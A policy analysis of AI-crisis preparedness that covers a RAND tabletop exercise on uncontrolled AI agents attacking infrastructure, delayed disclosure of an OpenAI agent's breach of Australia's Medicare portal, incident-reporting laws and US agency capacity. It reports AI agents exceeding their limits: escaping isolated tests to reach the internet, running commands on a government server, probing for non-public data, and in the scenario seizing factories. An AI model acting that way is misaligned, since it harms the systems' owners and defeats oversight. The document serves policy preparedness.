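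In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have since spread through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. The agents have no known motive and do not communicate.

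In all four runs, players focused mainly on attribution in the first turn. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond forcefully enough to prevent further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If uncontrolled AI agents were the cause, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

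Smith and colleagues drew seven key issues from the discussions:

1. Who carried out the attack, and was China involved?
2. What similar attacks might follow in the coming days?
3. Could the government shut down particular robots, vehicles and control systems without shutting down all of them?
4. Which vulnerable infrastructure should it disconnect first?
5. What would emergency measures do to the economy and society?
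6. How would the public respond?
7. What did the AI agents intend, and how could anyone communicate with them?

Officials could work on most of these without knowing the culprit. For example, a list of the water plants most in need of protection is useful no matter who attacked them. The players did not have such a list, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors instead.

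To answer these questions, the players wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace an agent to its origin or owner, and tell an accident from an intentional attack. They noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need a standing arrangement with their employers. They also wanted the government to be able to shut down selected machines, which would require legal powers and help from manufacturers, some of them abroad.

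Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and in one run they asked for communications that the agents could not have compromised. To fight back, they discussed options ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They asked for ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis, and for a back channel to China about uncontrolled AI. Wanting both suggests that they saw a middle ground between mobilising and cooperating, as when the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline open while aiming missiles at each other.

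Players also asked for five plans, or playbooks:

- messages to the public
- rapid cooperation with other countries
- selective shutdowns of infrastructure
- continued AI development for cyberdefence during an attack
- rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly on computer networks

The groups that discussed public messages could not agree on what to ask of civilians. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that civilians would probably smash equipment needed for the recovery.

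### How much the exercise can show

The players were not representative of the people who would manage such a crisis. The table gives the published numbers for each run, with totals added.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
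| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts, and the third run had no principals. RAND chose many of the other players because they had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, so they may have taken the threat of uncontrolled AI more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

RAND invited current officials from the departments of Defense (which it calls by its newer name, the Department of War), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. It listed no one from Homeland Security or Health. A former official may have had experience in those departments, and players could speak for posts they had never held. But the scenario involved dead civilians and failing water systems, and someone who had run a domestic emergency might have asked different questions.

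The script also limits what the results can show. RAND's researchers emphasised loss of control because they considered the possible harm very large, so the fact that players ended up fighting uncontrolled agents isn't evidence that this danger is likely. The players also got a confirmed answer about the cause after one week, which a real government might never receive. The exercise shows how players' preferences changed once they knew the cause, but not how they would have found it.

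Players would have made different requests in a different scenario. In the pandemic scenario described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), players wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. A capability that players request in several unrelated scenarios is probably a better investment than one they request in only one. Smith and colleagues plan to look for such overlaps. The material for this is growing, with Girven counting 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours.

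Notetakers recorded the discussions, including needs that players only implied. RAND analysts then judged which issues had mattered most, and the public can read only their summary. Peer reviewers checked the report, according to RAND's page for it, but the findings still rest on notes and judgment rather than measurement. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. When Smith and colleagues report that something came up in "all exercises", it is a useful sign that the four groups agreed, but it doesn't show how many players in each group did.

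The exercise also did not test whether any response would work. RAND had written both turns in advance, so a good decision in the first could not prevent the second. Players who asked for a way to trace agents quickly did not have to show that it would have changed the outcome. RAND may give players that ability in future runs and see how they use it. That would be a better test, but it would still test people's decisions more than the technology.

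Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", which is a reasonable way to use it. Four small groups can be enough to reveal a problem that planners had missed. In this case, experienced people would want nearly opposite policies towards China depending on a fact they did not have. This finding does not require a representative sample, because the reasoning behind it does not depend on the exercise.

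### When proof is worth waiting for

Leaders can respond to this problem by acting on their best guess or by waiting for better evidence. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show what the choice depends on. It combines deaths, money and military danger into a single figure for each loss, which no real government could do so neatly.

Suppose officials put the probability of a state attack at 0.4 and of an uncontrolled AI at 0.6. They expect these losses:

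| Response | If a state attacked | If the AI is uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the state | 20 | 100 |
| Cooperate with the state | 80 | 20 |

The expected loss from mobilising is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68. The expected loss from cooperating is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. If leaders have to choose now, they should cooperate.

If leaders knew the cause, they would choose correctly and lose 20 either way. Certainty is therefore worth 44 − 20 = 24. Waiting for it is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than 24 in losses, counting both the damage the attack does in the meantime and any lost chance to stop it.

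The best choice changes from cooperating to mobilising when the probability of a state attack, *p*, rises above about 0.57, where 20*p* + 100(1 − *p*) equals 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Advisers who put the probability at 0.1 and 0.5 should therefore recommend the same policy, while advisers at 0.5 and 0.65 should recommend opposite ones, even though their estimates are much closer together. Leaders can save time by first asking whether their advisers' estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.57.

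Real evidence rarely brings certainty. Suppose an investigation would give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whatever the true cause. Leaders who followed its findings would have an expected loss of 34.4, so the investigation would be worth 9.6, well under half the value of certainty. An investigation that was right less than two-thirds of the time would be worth nothing in this example, because cooperating would still have the lower expected loss even if the findings pointed to the state. Waiting a week for a vague intelligence assessment could easily be worse than acting at once.

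### Reducing the cost of waiting

Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise eased this dilemma by looking for no-regret actions, which are worth taking whatever the cause turns out to be. They suggested strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

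In the example, suppose that waiting two days for a definite answer would add a loss of 30. The total expected loss would be 50, which is worse than the 44 from cooperating immediately. If no-regret actions reduced the damage during those two days so that waiting added only 10, the total would fall to 30, and leaders should wait. The actions would add some loss of their own, but leaders would take them in either case, so that loss doesn't affect the comparison.

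Good defences can also help by making a wrong guess about the attacker easier to survive, which reduces the need for certainty. If they cut the loss from wrongly cooperating with an attacking state from 80 to 50, certainty would be worth 12 instead of 24, and waiting for it would barely be worthwhile if the delay caused a loss of 10.

Officials could come to regret some of these "no-regret" steps. If they isolate a data centre that turns out to have had no part in the crisis, its customers, perhaps including hospitals, will have lost service unnecessarily. Officials could still reasonably take that risk if the danger were great enough. Preparing a shutdown is closer to a no-regret step than ordering one, because officials can abandon a plan with little disruption.

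Some of the best no-regret actions would also help find the cause. Engineers can often disconnect an infected machine from the network without switching it off, which stops it from doing harm elsewhere and preserves the evidence in its memory. Victims can save a copy of everything the agents read. Governments can then ask every leading developer, at home and abroad, to search its logs for that text. In July, such a request from Hugging Face might have led OpenAI to its own agents several days earlier.

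## What companies know and must report

A government may well learn of an AI crisis from the company whose model caused it. The developer holds the logs and the model's weights, so its engineers can run the same model again and see whether it repeats the behaviour. Its staff know how they trained the model and which safeguards they had switched off. If the model is running on the company's own computers, they can also stop it within minutes, whereas an official would first have to find out whom to call.

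A government that wants to know whether AI agents have been in its systems depends heavily on how hard AI companies look and how candid they are about what they find. Hiring more experts would not give it the companies' records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's search for other incidents after the Hugging Face attack was costing it more than US$500,000 a day in October and occupied about 7,000 specialised chips. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the same inquiry it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account.

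RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues more broadly that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, partly because private firms do most of the frontier research. It draws on published literature, interviews with people in business and civil society, and five RAND tabletop exercises to examine how companies and civic groups could make up for some of what governments fail to do.

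The company that built a model isn't always the first to know when something goes wrong. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and the developer of a downloadable model may never see how people misuse it. An intelligence service might find a stolen model abroad before its owner noticed the theft. In each case, investigators would still want help from the people who built the model.

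### How a report travels, and where it stalls

If a monitoring tool flags an AI agent that has connected to a hospital's server in another country, an engineer first has to decide whether the alert points to a real problem. Monitoring tools raise many false alarms, so the engineer may dismiss it. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and let the test continue.

If the engineer passes the alert on, a security team has to work out what the agent reached and whether it is still there. Each answer tends to raise another question, and it isn't obvious when the team knows enough to tell anyone. The company's lawyers then have to decide which laws apply and whether a notice would amount to admitting an offence. They may write a notice so guarded that its reader can't tell how serious the problem is.

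The message then goes to a regulator, the victim or both. It may reach an office that handles routine software flaws, where nobody has reason to treat it as urgent. A national security agency might recognise it as part of a wider pattern, but only if the first office forwards it.

Foreign governments have the least certain place in this reporting chain. The company can notify the affected country's authorities directly, or tell its own government and let officials pass the message on. Notifying them directly is faster, but the company's own government may then hear of the incident from an angry ally. If the company goes through officials, they may delay the message, perhaps because it would reveal what a secret model can do. If the affected country is a rival, the company may also hesitate to describe a working attack to that country's security services.

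People at each of these steps can have sensible reasons to wait, and few rules specify when they must stop waiting. After the news about the German wiki, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment (AI behaviour that its makers did not intend), according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

### The Medicare portal

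The best-documented test of cross-border notification so far is a breach involving Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The breached website, run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, let researchers look up aggregate statistics. In November 2026 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the government's response almost hour by hour.

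On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. There it found a way to run instructions on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or kept its access.

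OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. The company did not tell Australia for another four weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

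The notice arrived by email at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, at an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check on Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. They rated its impact as low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency) and took the site offline that evening. The directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day and helped schedule a 22 September call with the company's security staff in San Francisco.

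Word reached ministers just as slowly. Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, heard about the breach on 17 September. The next day her staff saw reports that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents, and they worried that it would announce this one before the government was ready. The agency's chief information security officer said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent.

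The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of the breach on 19 September. That afternoon, someone in Gallagher's office had asked the security chief whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. Australia had launched the institute earlier that year, but Services Australia handled the breach as an ordinary cyber incident and did not think to contact the institute.

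The breach therefore went unrecorded for up to eight weeks. OpenAI then took at least four weeks to tell Australia, and the Australian government took nine days to tell its prime minister. Officials would presumably have moved faster if the email had described a failing hospital network. But they at first based their low rating on OpenAI's account of what its agent had done, and on 18 September they were still checking their logs for whether that account was complete.

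Early public statements were also incomplete. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at a press conference in New York in late September. Marles said that the agents' visits to three other websites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The later timeline describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from that institute. The omission made little practical difference because the attempt failed, but in a more serious incident a government would want to know about failed attempts too.

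On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised the company would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first and because its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical contacts. Both habits are common in cybersecurity, so other companies could easily make the same mistake.

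Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have found the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. The delay was a failure, but if companies decide that reporting isn't worth the trouble, governments may never learn of some breaches. There is some evidence that OpenAI has changed its practice. KBC reports that shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

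### What Australia's reviews recommended

The parliamentary committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them.

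Resident experts could help reduce delays in discovering incidents, which a reporting deadline doesn't address because it normally runs from the moment of discovery. A 24-hour rule could have removed most of the four weeks OpenAI took to write to Australia, but none of the eight weeks before it recorded the breach. Such a rule might even reward companies for not looking hard for incidents. An expert with access to the logs could at least ask whether anyone had looked. Australia would have trouble placing experts in San Francisco without the company's consent, but it could make access a condition of doing business in Australia.

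A separate rapid review by government agencies produced 18 recommendations, which Albanese accepted on 10 November. Under the recommendation on reporting, the government would only "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The published review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, however, reports that companies will have to disclose immediately when their models go rogue.

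The government's announced plans go further than that recommendation. They include an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials are also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Albanese has promised national standards by the end of 2026 that would set out how companies must notify the government, and legislation may follow in 2027. The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell how much the review blamed Australia's own nine-day delay.

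### What the law requires now

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, notes that California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies to report AI incidents. The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps run critical infrastructure.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Must the company tell another country? |
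|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
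| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", since August 2025 | The model's provider | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No country outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, with most duties delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 | The system's provider | The authority of the member state where the incident happened | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No country outside the EU |

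A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets more precise reporting deadlines for general-purpose models. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, to 15 days for some other harms.

Companies' reporting duties depend on how each law defines an incident, as well as on its deadlines. In California, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if it causes no such harm, when the deception shows a materially greater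 risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably met none of these tests. It would also have been unlikely to qualify as a serious incident in the EU, where the main tests are grave harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's four weeks of silence would therefore probably have been lawful under all of these rules, even if the agent had entered a website in Sacramento instead of one in Australia. Older data breach laws might have applied if the agent had taken personal records. None of the AI laws requires an American company to warn a foreign government just because its agent has been inside that government's systems. The EU comes closest to requiring notice across borders, because foreign companies that sell there must report there, but its rule protects only EU members.

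A company's home authorities could pass a warning on to foreign governments. California's law lets its officials send reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. An Australian minister might therefore have to wait for a report to go from a company to Sacramento, then to Washington, then to Canberra, with no deadline after the first step.

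### A proposed American regime

Alejandro Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a stricter federal system in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). He models it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. He groups frontier AI with these fields because a worst-case failure in any of them could kill thousands of people within months.

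In the first phase, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model to the public. This would be a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack the electricity grid, and then found a novice using it to do so, it would have to report the incident.

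Ortega prefers this to the definition of a serious AI hazard from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. That definition covers events that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. An engineer on night duty might not know whether an attack on a water plant's website meets that standard. Checking the event against a list of claims should be quicker, though Ortega concedes that some cases would still be hard to judge.

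The second phase begins when the developer discovers an incident. The developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours, through a phone line or inbox that someone monitors around the clock. The agency could then coordinate containment with other departments and private companies. In the third phase, the agency could investigate the cause and order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

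The 24-hour limit resembles existing American rules. Nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to report that a genetically engineered organism has escaped containment, and airlines must report accidents immediately. These industries also report near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator in Connecticut reported that a backup containment structure had been inoperable for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

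Investigations in these industries have often led to new rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear regulator stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. After the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, the aviation regulator raised the minimum experience for airline co-pilots from 190 flying hours to 1,500.

Ortega works through a case in which a developer finds that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid, presumably to shut the grid down. The developer had claimed in its security case that its safeguards would stop such misuse, so the misuse counts as an incident. Within six hours the developer blocks the attacker's access and calls the agency with what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid operator, confirms that the attack has not yet happened, and passes the attacker's details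 to the police.

Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency begins its investigation. It obtains the attacker's full exchanges with the model and finds a new trick for getting past the safeguards. It then orders developers to test their models against similar tricks before release and to cover deceptive emails in their security cases.

The example is an easy case because the developer notices the misuse in time and everyone involved is in one country. If the attacker had been preparing the same emails for grid workers in Canada, the agency would have needed a contact there, and the proposal doesn't provide for one.

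Its bigger weakness is that it covers only models already released to the public. Unreleased models carried out the Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write security cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had done so, it would probably have claimed that agents in isolated tests could not reach the internet. Its staff saw agents do exactly that in late May, so the government would have had a warning roughly six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, though it might not have acted on it.

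Older industries show that American companies can work under such duties, but AI incidents are harder to notice than a plane crash. In aviation, one body investigates accidents and another makes the rules, while Ortega would give both powers to the same agency. That would be quicker, but the agency might be reluctant to blame its own rules for an incident.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

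Companies may send so many reports that officials miss the important ones. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) compares this problem to that of a firm's security team, which misses attacks if it defines them too narrowly and wastes time if it defines them too broadly. Ortega proposes requiring reports only about events that undermine a developer's claim about national security. But that gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, so he suggests that the agency could review each security case before the model's release. Setting different deadlines for different levels of danger, as in nuclear power, would also help officials decide which reports to read first.

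Trade secrets are a smaller problem in the first report than in the investigation that follows. Ortega's initial notice would describe the incident, its effects and the company's response. OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained the breach in a few sentences without revealing how the model worked. But an investigator might need the model's logs and some access to its inner workings. Nuclear inspectors also see commercial secrets and can face legal penalties for passing them on. California's law requires officials to consider trade secrets before sharing a report, and exempts the reports from public records requests.

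The legal risk to companies is more serious, because a frank report could become evidence against them. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents, and Australia's proposed offence would add criminal penalties. If companies expect punishment whenever they report, their lawyers will advise them to investigate slowly and write little down. Australia's government seems aware of this problem. According to HeadTopics, companies that make timely reports should get some protection from penalties.

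An AI reporting rule modeled on aviation's could protect a company that promptly reports an agent's trespass without excusing one that had ignored earlier warnings. American pilots can report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

A leaked report of an unrepaired flaw could help other attackers, and the Medicare site stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI's email. The sensible response is to tell the victim and the national security agency at once and keep the technical details from everyone else until the flaw is repaired. A leak can also embarrass a government before it has decided what to say, which was a large part of what worried Gallagher's staff. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, because other agencies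 may be running the same vulnerable software and need the warning.

### Deciding beforehand what a report sets off

A prompt report achieves little if nobody has decided what to do with it. The Future Society makes this point, and says the United States has no federal plan for when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In September, Australia had the agencies and officials it needed to respond, including a signals agency, a cyber coordinator and an AI institute, but the email did not automatically go to any of them.

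Some of the remedy is easy to put in place. Ortega suggests that developers and the government each name a contact for incidents. Governments could share those names with their allies, so that a company in California would know whom to call in Canberra at night. They could also agree with developers on a few actions to take before the full facts are known, such as pausing the agent, saving its logs and giving the affected organisation enough detail to search its own systems. A company could take these steps voluntarily within hours, and if it had agreed to them in advance, its staff would not have to argue about whether the evidence was good enough yet.

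## The agencies drawn in beyond defence and intelligence

A warning from an AI company is most useful to the people who run whatever is at risk. In a large crisis, most of those people would work for hospitals, banks, airlines and power companies. Defence and intelligence agencies can find out what a foreign government is planning and strike back, but they don't know which hospitals are short of insulin and can't lend money to a bank.

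In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble answering calls. Many British doctors lost access to patients' records the same morning. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The failure involved neither advanced AI nor an attack, so defence and intelligence agencies had little to contribute.

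The table shows which American agencies would do this kind of work in an AI crisis, and what each would probably lack.

| Function | Main agencies | Task at home | Counterpart or task abroad | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and markets | Treasury, Federal Reserve, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Keep payments moving, support banks, halt trading if necessary | Foreign finance ministries, central banks and market regulators | The Federal Reserve and SEC have no regular seat at the Principals Committee |
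| Power | Department of Energy | Coordinate protection and repairs with power companies | Canada and Mexico, whose grids connect to American ones | Direct control of most power stations and lines |
| Hospitals and disease | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Track disease, support hospitals, release stockpiled medicines | Foreign health ministries and the World Health Organization | Staff at the CDC; a regular committee seat |
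| Transport | Department of Transportation, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Keep planes, trains and freight moving, or stop them safely | Foreign aviation and transport authorities | A regular committee seat |
| Food | Department of Agriculture, Food and Drug Administration | Keep food safe and in supply | Food agencies of trading partners | A regular committee seat; companies' stock figures |
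| Water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Warn and advise water systems | Canadian and Mexican authorities on shared waters | A regular committee seat; security specialists at small water systems |
| Communications | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Track network failures, protect emergency calls | Foreign regulators; licences for undersea cables | A regular committee seat |
| Emergency relief | Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Coordinate federal help for states | Foreign offers of help, through the State Department | Staff |
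| Civilian cyberdefence | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warn and assist agencies and infrastructure owners | Foreign cyber agencies | Staff, some of them waiting for security clearances |
| Testing AI models | Department of Commerce, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Find out what a model can do | Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies | Guaranteed access to companies' models and experts |
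| Local response | States, cities and utilities | Run most police, public health, water and power services | Neighbours across the border | Security clearances, secure communications, AI specialists |

### Money, power and other essential services

The Federal Reserve runs Fedwire, which banks use to send one another more than $4 trillion on an average working day. If AI agents got into several banks and issued false transfers, officials would need to decide within hours whether to keep Fedwire open and sort out the false payments later, or stop it and leave companies unable to pay wages. The SEC, which regulates financial markets, would face a similar choice about share trading. Foreign banks also need dollars. During the market panic of 2020, the Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks, which owed it almost $450 billion by late May. The treasury secretary can speak for finance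 in general at the Principals Committee, but may not know what the Federal Reserve's engineers have just found.

A power failure can spread across a border along transmission lines. In August 2003, lines in Ohio failed while a software fault disabled the alarms in a control room, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The two governments investigated together. In an AI crisis, the Energy Department would depend on power companies to tell it what the AI agents were doing. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise likewise expected the government to need information from whoever owned or operated the affected networks.

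Disruptions to food supplies can also quickly become a diplomatic matter. In 2021, criminals locked the computers of the meat company JBS, stopping work at plants in the United States, Canada and Australia. The Department of Agriculture asked other meatpackers to help keep up supplies, while the White House raised the attack with Moscow because the criminals were probably based in Russia. Transport disruptions can affect neighbouring countries too. When the FAA closed American airspace in September 2001, more than 200 airliners landed in Canada instead.

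The FCC licenses undersea cables and collects outage reports from telephone companies, so it could help work out whether an internet problem began at home or abroad. The EPA advises roughly 150,000 public water systems, many of them too small to employ a computer security specialist.

Few people at any of these agencies could analyse an unfamiliar AI model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for dangerous abilities, so the other agencies would ask it whether a particular model could have done what the victims describe. If the banks, power companies and hospitals all wanted an answer on the first morning, someone would have to decide whose question to answer first.

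### Staff cuts at CISA, FEMA and the CDC

Three of the agencies that would do much of the civilian work have lost many employees since January 2025. CISA's workforce had shrunk by nearly 1,000 people, or almost a third, by November 2026, according to figures in MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. They complained that little was known about how it had replaced the lost expertise, according to Greig's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (2026).

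The administration has since started to rebuild CISA. On 25 November the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even then, CISA would probably have several hundred fewer staff than in January 2025. Yet the administration's budget proposal for 2027 would eliminate about 867 positions. Some recruits also can't start until they receive security clearance, and about 250 were waiting for it in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

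Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, told senators that more money does not necessarily buy more security. He has a point, because security also depends on what the agency's staff work on. Under its October strategy, CISA plans to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", which prepare for the loss of a service regardless of the cause (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review*, 2026). These approaches seem particularly useful in an AI crisis, when nobody may know the cause for days. CISA still intends to concentrate on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, and it has a new programme to help operators keep essential services running during major disruptions. It hasn't yet said which of its other services will shrink.

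FEMA's staff losses are larger. More than 4,300 employees left in the 2025 fiscal year, over twice as many as the year before, and another 2,500 had left by May 2026, according to GAO figures reported in UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*. These figures don't subtract new hires. The GAO found that FEMA had cut staff without considering the effect on future disasters and had no strategic workforce plan (Newhouse, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*, 2026). It also considered the agency at risk of failure and said it was operating "in uncertainty and confusion" (Frank, *GAO*, 2026).

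In September a federal judge ruled that the Department of Homeland Security had unlawfully ordered FEMA to halve its staff. The department's secretary, Markwayne Mullin, argued that new technology would let a smaller agency do the job (Heckman, *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut*, 2026). Better technology might well speed up aid payments, but relying on it would be less reassuring in a crisis that began with a failure of computer systems.

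Staffing at the CDC has fallen by about 30 per cent, according to a union-backed analysis reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. A union says in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) that the agency's rehiring has lagged behind that of other federal health agencies. Heckman's *CDC hiring plan and more permanent leadership coming soon, director tells staff* (2026) reports that CDC leaders said in October they had nearly finished a hiring plan, but that employees had been hearing similar messages since March.

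The CDC's deputy director, Jennifer Shuford, resigned later that month after four months in the job. Demetre Daskalakis, who had resigned as the agency's top immunisation official the year before, said in KJZZ's *Former CDC official on latest resignation* (2026) that more than 20 political appointees now worked in the director's office, which had often had one or two. Daskalakis is a critic of the current leadership, but an agency that keeps replacing its senior scientists will probably find it harder to give the White House quick and confident advice.

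Cuts to agencies do not always cause failures. The newsletter Banner and Backbone's *The Government Cut People First. Here’s What the Record Shows It Cost* reviewed 12 federal lapses since January 2025 and found official records tying only two of them to lost capacity. One was FEMA's telephone helpline during the Texas floods of July 2025. Earlier that year FEMA had halved its extra support for busy periods, and after the floods the share of unanswered calls reached 84 per cent. This is a warning for an AI crisis, in which many more people might call at once, but it doesn't show that CISA or the CDC would fail in the same way.

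### States, cities and utilities

In the United States, most of the people who would respond in the first hours work outside the federal government. Cities run fire services and many water systems, states license hospitals and direct much of public health, and private companies own most of the power grid. These organizations can often act before federal agencies agree on what is happening. For instance, a water engineer can disconnect a pumping station and run it by hand if the manual controls still work. Germany and Australia also leave much of the responsibility for these services to their states.

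Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted manual backups like these, and shutdown switches built into machines. But when they discussed how to install such switches across many connected products, two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets an official stop every delivery robot in a city would also be valuable to an attacker.

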